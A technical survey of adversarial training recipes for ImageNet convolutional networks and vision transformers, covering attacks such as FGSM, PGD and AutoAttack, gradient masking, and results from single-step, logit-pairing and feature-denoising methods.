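# Adversarial training recipes for ImageNet-scale convolutional networks and vision transformers

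## Adversarial training and how robust accuracy on ImageNet is measured

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs. At each training step, an algorithm alters the images slightly to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered images under their original labels. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial training as arguably the most effective defense. Most early work used small images. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, is much harder, and since 2016 researchers have published training recipes for it, first for convolutional networks and later for vision transformers. The recipes differ in the network, attack, image augmentation, training length and starting weights. Researchers compare them mainly by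 robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong even though it looks to a person just like one the classifier gets right. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and reported that examples built against one network often fool others with different layers or training data. Ordinary training gives a network no defense against such examples. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists a normally trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, that classifies 76.52% of ImageNet test images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker may shift every color value by up to 4/255, which is four brightness levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

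*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of this failure. If a unit computes a weighted sum w·x of its inputs, adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. When no input may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice is η = ε·sign(w), which shifts the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε is fixed. A color image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so at ε = 4/255 the shift is about 2,360m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum. On handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, a network trained on random noise misclassified 86.2%, and an adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%.

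Later researchers have proposed other causes of adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) objects that some adversarial examples do not directly use such patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose superposition as the cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can change many of them at once. In toy models, they found that changing the overlap changed the vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced the overlap. On ImageNet networks, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and only with an indirect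 measure of overlap. They write that no explanation is widely accepted. Adversarial training can be used without one because it needs only a loss and a way to increase it.

### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$L_{\max}(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_{\max}(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

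Here x is an image, y is its correct label, 𝒟 is the distribution of such pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟. The network's weights are θ, the perturbation is δ, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and L_max is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The inner maximization is an attack that finds the δ that increases the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer minimization trains the network by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss under that attack. In practice, training runs an attack on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images.

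If the exact inner maximum were small enough for a given image, no perturbation in S could change the network's answer. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so estimates of robustness depend on how good the approximate attack is. Mądry and colleagues started an attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two small datasets, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is evidence that better maxima are hard to find by following gradients, but it does not prove that none exist. The same experiments indicated that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

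The set S is the threat model. Most ImageNet work bounds the ℓ∞ norm of δ, the largest change to any single color value, and sets the bound, or perturbation budget, at ε = 4/255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) tests models at ε = 2 in ℓ2 and ε = 75 in ℓ1, with color values running from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows four color values to go from black to full brightness, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A change of 4/255 to every value in a 224×224 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, far over the ℓ2 budget. Neither set contains the other, so a model trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations may still fail against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which are unseen attacks for that model.

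### FGSM, PGD and APGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, approximates the inner maximum in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each color value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the sign of this gradient. Suppose the red value of one pixel is 120 on the 0–255 scale. With ε = 4/255, it can change to any value from 116 to 124. FGSM sets it to 124 if more red raises the loss and to 116 if less red raises it.

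Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π returns the image to the allowed set after every step. Suppose the same red value starts at a random point in its range, say 121, with α = 2/255. A positive gradient moves it to 123. A second positive gradient would move it to 125, which is out of range, so the projection brings it back to 124. Because the other pixels have changed too, the gradient for this one may now be negative, in which case the third step moves it to 122. PGD-3 ends there, two levels away from the FGSM result.

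The extra steps matter because a deep network's loss is not linear over the allowed range of perturbations. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, where the loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum. On deep networks, Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient, and a single step along that gradient cannot reach them.

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel across its full allowed range. At set checkpoints (in a 100-step run, after 22, 41, 57 and 70 steps, and then more often), it halves the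 step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved while the step size stayed the same. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far. It also adds momentum, so each update keeps part of the previous one. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models with ℓ∞ defenses.

### From an attack to a score

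These are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs.

Strictly, a model's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in S. Computing this is intractable in general. As Croce and colleagues stress, an attack gives only an upper bound, since a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under a better one. A weak attack therefore overestimates robust accuracy.

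Gradient masking is the most notorious cause of inflated robust accuracy. The network's gradients become useless to the attack while adversarial examples remain close by. Scaling a classifier's logits, its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, can be enough to cause it. Multiplying them all by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the winning class approaches 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published model in this condition, and dividing its logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Masking can also come from operations without a usable derivative or from randomness inside the defense, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. It was once common. *Obfuscated Gradients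 Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. Single-step training can also inflate scores through label leaking, in which the perturbation itself gives away the correct class.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases without any tuning by hand. It has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, in one run of 100 steps toward any wrong class.
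- APGD on the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, with 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), again with 100 steps toward each of nine classes. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, whereas APGD fixes the size and maximizes the loss.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

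The DLR loss is a direct answer to the scaling problem. For a target class t it equals

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten and leaves the ratio alone.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Nearly all scored below their published figures, 13 of them by more than 10%. They presented it as a minimum test for new defenses, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and lists the same four attacks. Some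 papers use substitutes that need less compute, which is one reason published scores are not always directly comparable. Singh and colleagues put the gap between full AutoAttack and a short run of targeted APGD at roughly 1 to 2 points.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same input and run no optimization loop at test time, because standard attacks are unreliable on other models. It also raises a warning when Square Attack brings the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, a typical sign of gradient masking. This rule came from a model that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when Square Attack had 30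 restarts instead of one.

Running four attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too much compute, so *RobustBench* (2020) uses a fixed random sample of 5,000. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 for every model. Submitters choose their own preprocessing and input resolution; a common choice is to resize the image to 256 pixels and crop the central 224. Randomness in the attacks barely changes the measured accuracy. Four runs on a ResNet-18 averaged 25.31% with a standard deviation of 0.010. The choice of images has a larger effect, with a standard error of about 0.7 points for a model near 50% accuracy.

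### Networks and augmentations

A ResNet is a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The image shrinks from one stage of the network to the next. Shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep stacks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a token. Its self-attention layers update each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. The number of tokens stays the same from the first block to the last.

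Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows of neighboring patches and shifts the windows between layers so that information can pass between them. It reduces the resolution of its feature maps in stages, as a ResNet does.

ConvNeXt is a ResNet redesigned partly to resemble Swin. It keeps the convolutions and still reduces resolution in stages, but it first splits the image into 4×4-pixel patches.

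The letter after a model's name gives its size, from T (tiny) through S and B to L (large). ConvNeXt-T has 28.6 million parameters and ConvNeXt-B has 88.6 million. The stem is the input layer. A PatchStem cuts the image into separate patches in one operation, while a ConvStem shrinks it gradually with several small convolutions.

Augmentation changes the training images at random so that the network does not memorize them. Light augmentation consists of random crops, horizontal flips and color jitter, which varies brightness, contrast and saturation. Heavy augmentation uses one or more of four stronger methods. RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list that includes rotation, shearing and contrast changes, and applies them at a set strength. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% truck has the label 0.7 cat,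 0.3 truck. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers. Random Erasing overwrites a random rectangle with noise or a constant. In adversarial training, the attack normally perturbs the image after augmentation.

### Why ImageNet costs more than CIFAR-10

Researchers developed much of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 32×32-pixel images. An ImageNet input at 224×224 has 49 times as many values for an attacker to change. ImageNet also has 999 wrong classes for each image instead of nine, and many are similar to the right one, such as related dog breeds. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but under 1% on ImageNet, where it uses the nine that score highest. The tables in Croce and colleagues include two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from the same software library.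 The CIFAR-10 model has 49.25% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, and the ImageNet model has 29.22% at 4/255.

The larger obstacle is computation. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient for the image, and the weight update needs one more of each. Training with a k-step attack therefore costs about k+1 forward-backward passes per update, where normal training costs one. An epoch is one run through the training set, so the total in units of normal epochs is

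$$\text{cost} \approx \text{epochs} \times (k+1)$$

Training for 50 epochs with a 2-step attack comes to 50 × 3 = 150 units. Training for 75 epochs with one step (75 × 2) or 37.5 epochs with three steps (37.5 × 4) also comes to 150 units, and Singh and colleagues use this equivalence to compare recipes. With about 1.28 million training images, 150 units means some 190 million forward-backward passes over single images. The compute per pass depends on the network. A ViT-B needs 17.6 billion operations to process one image and a ViT-S needs 4.6 billion, so the same schedule takes nearly four times as much compute on the larger model.

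## Single-step adversarial training of Inception networks, 2016 to 2018

Adversarial training takes more computation with each added attack step, so the first attempts on ImageNet used single-step attacks. The resulting networks were almost as accurate under these attacks as on clean images, but their accuracy collapsed under attacks with more steps. Most of the networks came from the Inception family, convolutional networks whose blocks apply filters of several sizes side by side. The usual ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, four times the later standard. Most of the attacks were targeted, meaning they pushed each image toward a chosen wrong class.

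### The 2016 recipe

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 with a variant of FGSM. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, their variant lowers it for y_LL, the class to which the network currently gives the lowest probability:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

If the least likely class for a photograph of a terrier is "airliner", every color value moves by ε in the direction that makes "airliner" more probable.

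Training ran on 50 machines, each with batches of 32 images. In every batch the algorithm replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and left the other 16 clean. The loss for a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}} L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\in\text{adv}} L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\right)$$

with λ = 0.3, so the clean images carried about 77% of the weight. Kurakin and colleagues mixed the two kinds because of batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch. They found it important for each batch to contain both. They also varied k. With 4 adversarial images per batch, accuracy was 78.3% on clean images and 65.8% under the one-step least-likely-class attack at 16/255. With 16 the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%, and with all 32 they were 76.3% and 75.8%. Going beyond half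 therefore cost clean accuracy and gained almost nothing.

The advice to mix clean and adversarial images in training did not hold up against stronger attacks. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a ResNet-152 with a 30-step targeted attack at 16/255 and tested it against a 2,000-step attack targeting random classes. Accuracy was 20.9% when they trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and 39.2% when they trained on adversarial images alone. They traced the difference to batch normalization, since clean and adversarial images produce different statistics and one shared estimate fits neither well.

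Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a fixed perturbation size ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε for each training image. The draws came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, restricted to the range from 0 to 16 brightness levels, and about 72% of them fell below 8.

A run took about 150,000 iterations, or 187 epochs. Half the images needed one extra forward-backward pass, so the total compute was roughly 280 units in the measure of the previous section. The first 10,000 iterations used only clean images, mainly so that many experiments could share a starting point. Delaying the adversarial images further lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4 points.

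The table gives the results in percent. The iterative attacks moved each color value by one brightness level per step and took 5, 10 and 20 steps at the three budgets.

| Attack | Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, toward least likely class | Standard | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| One step, toward least likely class | Adversarial | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Iterative, toward least likely class | Standard | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
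| Iterative, toward least likely class | Adversarial | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Iterative, untargeted | Standard | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Iterative, untargeted | Adversarial | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%, and the one-step attack reduced the trained network's accuracy by only a few more points. Against a 20-step attack targeting the least likely class, however, the same training raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

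Accuracy under the one-step attack rose slightly as the perturbation budget grew. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attack must have missed perturbations that fool the model. The untargeted iterative attack was also weak. It left 23.2% accuracy at 16/255, while the targeted attack left 1.5%. Any wrong class counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so true robust accuracy at that budget was at most 1.5%.

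Kurakin and colleagues reported that their models failed against iterative attacks and that training on iterative examples did not help. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Doubling the number of filters in every layer brought accuracy close to clean accuracy under one-step attacks, but not under iterative ones.

Single-step adversarial training did offer some protection against black-box attackers, who must compute perturbations on their own network and hope that they transfer. The iterative attacks that broke the defense transferred less often than one-step attacks. Among images that fooled one normally trained Inception v3 at 16/255, 56% of one-step FGSM images also fooled a second copy, compared with 13% of 20-step images aimed at the least likely class.

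### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had a reason to avoid plain FGSM, which seemed to help the classifier when they used it for both training and testing. The network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, but 87.0% of images perturbed by this one-step untargeted attack at 16/255 and 88.7% at 8/255.

The effect occurs because FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the perturbation. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph of a husky as a wolf. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss for "husky" and adds the resulting pattern to the image. During training, patterns computed for "husky" always came with the label "husky", so the network could learn to treat them as evidence for that class. The attacked photograph contains the same kind of pattern at test time, so the network can classify it correctly even though it misclassified the clean image. Perturbations from a single gradient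 step are simple and regular enough for the network to recognize. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognize.

The remedy is an attack that does not use the correct label. The least likely class depends only on the image and the network's output, so a perturbation targeting it cannot add information about the correct label that the clean image lacked. In a matching experiment, a network trained and tested with the one-step least-likely-class attack reached 77.3% accuracy on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images with a perturbation size of 16/255.

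For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the correct label in FGSM with the network's predicted label, but this version worked poorly as a training attack. After 90,000 iterations, a network trained on it had 40.0% accuracy under one-step untargeted FGSM at 16/255, compared with 36.7% for a network with no adversarial training and 72.2% for one trained on attacks targeting the least likely class.

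They also found label leaking in the handwritten-digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues. With one-step untargeted FGSM, it peaked at a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, where it affected 79 of 10,000 test images. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

### How single-step training distorts gradients

Removing the label from the attack left a deeper problem. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that in single-step training the same weights determine both the loss and the perturbation. A network can reach a low training loss by resisting every perturbation within the budget. It can also reach one by having gradients that lead the single step to a harmless perturbation, in which case

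$$L(\theta,x_{\text{FGSM}},y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The training objective does not favor real resistance over this degenerate solution, which is a form of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

They then looked for the effect in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. For 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after one step toward the least likely class with the loss from an iterative attack. The single step achieved 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the one-step and multi-step perturbations also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with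 0.13 in the standard network. Its gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so the effect was not simply due to shrinking gradients. Plots showed that the loss surface curved sharply close to each image, so the slope at the image gave little information about the surface a short distance away.

Transferred attacks gave further evidence that the adversarially trained network's gradients were a poor guide for attacks. At a perturbation size of 16/256, the network had 73.4% accuracy against a one-step least-likely-class attack on its own gradients, but 63.7% when Tramèr and colleagues computed the same attack on an undefended Inception v4. A white-box attacker can always use a black-box attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is using bad gradients. The transfer result also weakened the hope that the 2016 recipe protected against black-box attacks.

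If the misleading curvature sits close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by first moving a little way off in a random direction. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea:

$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\mathcal N(0,I)),\qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' - (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y_{LL})\big)$$

With α = ε/2, the attack uses half of the perturbation budget for random noise and half for a single gradient step. At ε = 16/256, it reduced the network's accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%. Two gradient steps toward the least likely class, with no random start, reduced it only to 41.7%, so for this network a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image.

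Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on an untargeted version of the randomized single-step attack, with a budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 scale. The network's accuracy was above 90% against the randomized single-step attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Other researchers later made single-step training with random starts work on ImageNet.

### Perturbations from other networks

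Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the training perturbations on other networks that are already trained and held fixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so these perturbations still approximate the inner maximum reasonably well. They do not depend on the weights being trained, so training cannot weaken them.

For each batch, the algorithm randomly chose the current network or one of the fixed networks, computed one-step least-likely-class perturbations on it, and applied them to half of the images. One Inception v3 was trained with two fixed networks, a standard Inception v3 and a ResNet-50. Another added a third, Inception-ResNet v2, which is a larger Inception network with shortcuts. Training converged more slowly than in the 2016 recipe, after about 280 epochs instead of 187, partly because the batches were smaller.

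Tramèr and colleagues tested on 10,000 images with perturbations of up to 16/256. The table gives accuracy in percent. The white-box attack takes one step toward the least likely class. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. These attacks were one-step and iterative, targeted and untargeted, and the strongest were one-step untargeted FGSM attacks.

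| Network and training | Clean | One-step white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 78.0 | 30.4 | 48.8 |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 78.0 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8 | 56.7 | 66.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 80.4 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
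| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 80.2 | 78.6 | 65.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 79.8 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

The ensemble method lowered one-step white-box accuracy somewhat but improved resistance to transferred attacks. Adding a third fixed network improved results against transferred attacks by only 0.6 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from separating the attack from the network being trained, and less from variety among the attacks. Gradient masking also declined, as the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 ensembles, compared with 7% after ordinary single-step training.

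Ensemble training hardly changed white-box robustness. The ensemble networks did about as badly as the 2016 network against iterative attacks and against the single-step attack with a random start. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that ensemble training had 1.3% white-box accuracy under targeted attacks of up to 10 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

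The black-box result held up somewhat better. The Inception-ResNet v2 placed first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 contest on defenses against black-box attacks, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. However, Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical bound on the error covered only future attackers that were, on average, not much stronger than those in training. Kannan and colleagues soon found a stronger attack. They computed iterative perturbations toward random classes on one of their own networks, with at most 10 steps at 16/255, and reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. A later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that more elaborate black-box attacks significantly reduced the accuracy of its models.

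### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues returned to multi-step training, which had failed in 2016, but with the randomly started PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues. Inception v3 took about six days to train on 50 GPU workers with a combined batch of 1,600 images. Their baseline trained on clean and adversarial images together. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) added a penalty on the difference between the logits of each clean image x and those of its adversarial version x̃:

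$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(\tilde x_i;\theta)\big)$$

J is the baseline's loss on both kinds of image, f gives the logits, D is an L2 loss, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Ordinary adversarial training gives a cat image and its altered copy the same label, but provides no signal that the copy is more similar to that image than to other cat images. Kannan and colleagues argued that the penalty provides this signal and steers the network toward meaningful features.

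"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reports white-box accuracy of 27.9% for ALP on Inception v3 and 30.2% on ResNet-101, against 3.9% for the baseline. Each figure is the lowest accuracy across a set of targeted attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to 10 steps. The paper lists 1.5% for the 2016 recipe, which matches the 20-step result of Kurakin and colleagues in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. If the paper reused that result, the 2016 recipe was tested against 20 attack steps and ALP against at most 10.

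Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP network from the official code release. PGD toward random target classes, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the network predicted the target class for 98.6% of images. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Raising the step count in the official evaluation code from 20 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. Plots of the loss around test images showed that ALP sometimes produced a bumpier surface with a lower loss close to the image, so gradient ascent needed more steps to succeed.

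Engstrom and colleagues also found that ALP departed from the min-max objective in two ways. It included the loss on clean images, and its training attack lowered the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct class. A defense that withstands only targeted attacks is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks.

Both the attack and the network differed between the two evaluations, so either could have contributed to the gap between 27.9% and 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. According to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the code accompanying the re-evaluation, the attacked network was a ResNet-50 for ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based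 Attacks*, add that this network was trained with a classification loss on clean examples only, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding ALP to training on a mix of clean and adversarial examples.

Two further evaluations each tested a fixed network against different attacks. Mosbach and colleagues tested another released ALP model on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. Xie and Yuille retrained an ALP model on full ImageNet with settings close to the original. All the attacks in the table were targeted, with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

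| Evaluation | Network and data | Steps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | up to 10 | 27.9 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet-50, 64×64 ImageNet | up to 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 31.8 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | same network | 400, best of 100 starts | 3.6 |
| Xie and Yuille | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 10 | 38.1 |
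| Xie and Yuille | same network | 2,000 | 2.1 |

The retrained ResNet-101 is the most informative case because it was trained with the published recipe and still lost nearly all of its accuracy when the attack ran longer. The unreleased models might have done better, but a 10-step test could not have shown that.

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own Tiny ImageNet networks with and without logit pairing, then attacked them at 16/255, using 400 targeted steps and 100 starts. Logit pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of the training images were adversarial, but only from 16.3% to 16.5% when all of them were. The researchers could not rule out that these gains came from a distorted loss surface.

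A longer training attack made far more difference. When Xie and Yuille extended it from 10 to 30 steps on a ResNet-152 with ALP, accuracy under a 2,000-step targeted attack at 16/255 rose from 3.3% to 23.0%. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) included attacks of up to 2,000 steps in its standard evaluation.

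## Feature denoising in a ResNet-152, 2018

Cihang Xie, Yuxin Wu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research trained the first ImageNet networks that kept much of their accuracy under 2,000-step attacks. Their paper, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, is named after a component they added to a ResNet, but most of the improvement came from the training. Kannan and colleagues had already used multi-step training on ImageNet and had the best previous result, with a method called adversarial logit pairing. Xie's group trained with 30 attack steps, compared with 10 for Kannan's group, and used no clean images.

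### Noise in the feature maps

A convolutional layer outputs one feature map per channel, a grid showing how strongly a learned filter responds at each position in the image. Xie, Wu and colleagues compared these maps for clean and attacked images in the middle of a normally trained ResNet-50. For a clean image of a digital clock, one map responds mainly to the informative parts of the picture. The attacked copy differs by at most 16 brightness levels per color value, yet the same map is active across regions with nothing relevant in them. The network classified that copy as a space heater.

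The attack's budget limits only the change to the pixels. The change to the features grows from layer to layer until the false activations can overwhelm the real ones. The evidence for this is mostly visual. The researchers found it hard to measure the noise and compare it between networks, because a new block or a different training method changes the scale of all the features.

### The denoising block

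The block takes a layer's feature maps x as input and first computes a non-local mean. At each position i, this replaces the features with a weighted average over every position in the map:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{\mathcal C(x)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal L} f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Here x_i is the vector of all channel values at position i, ℒ is the set of all positions, f is a weight that depends on how similar two positions are, and 𝒞 is a normalizing factor. The best version, called Gaussian, uses

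$$f(x_i,x_j)=e^{\theta(x_i)^{T}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt d},\qquad \mathcal C(x)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal L} f(x_i,x_j)$$

where θ and φ are learned linear maps and d is the number of channels. The weights for each position then add up to 1.

Suppose one position on a plain wall has a false activation of 10 in some channel, and nine other wall positions have 0 there. If the ten positions are similar enough in their other channels to share the weight equally, averaging reduces the false activation to 1. The weights are computed as in a transformer's self-attention. But self-attention usually averages a transformed copy of the features, while this block averages the features themselves, so each channel keeps its meaning.

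Averaging also blurs useful detail, and the remaining two parts of the block compensate for that. A 1×1 convolution, which forms learned combinations of the channels at each position separately, processes the averaged features. A residual connection then adds the result to the original input:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

W is the 1×1 convolution. Its weights, trained with the rest of the network, determine how strongly the averaged features count relative to the unfiltered ones. By default, the researchers put one denoising block at the end of each of the ResNet's four stages.

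Every operation in the denoising block is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it. Some earlier defenses cleaned up the pixels with non-differentiable operations, and attackers got around them by approximating the missing gradients.

### Training on 128 GPUs

For each batch, PGD took 30 steps of size 1/255 toward a randomly chosen wrong class, within a budget of 16/255. It started from the clean image in 20% of batches and from a random point within the budget in the rest. The network trained only on the perturbed images.

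Training ran for 110 epochs on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 images each, for a total batch size of 4,096. The learning rate fell tenfold after each of epochs 35, 70 and 95. Training took about 38 hours for a plain ResNet-101 and about 52 for a plain ResNet-152. The compute was equivalent to 110 × 31 = 3,410 normal epochs, about 12 times that of the 2016 Inception recipe.

### What the training gained and what the blocks added

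The table compares two ResNet-152s trained this way, one plain and one with four Gaussian blocks. The attacks are targeted PGD at 16/255, and accuracy is in percent. The plain network's 100-step figure comes from Xie and Yuille. Their network was trained with the same code and matches the plain network in the other three columns.

| Network | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
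| Plain ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |

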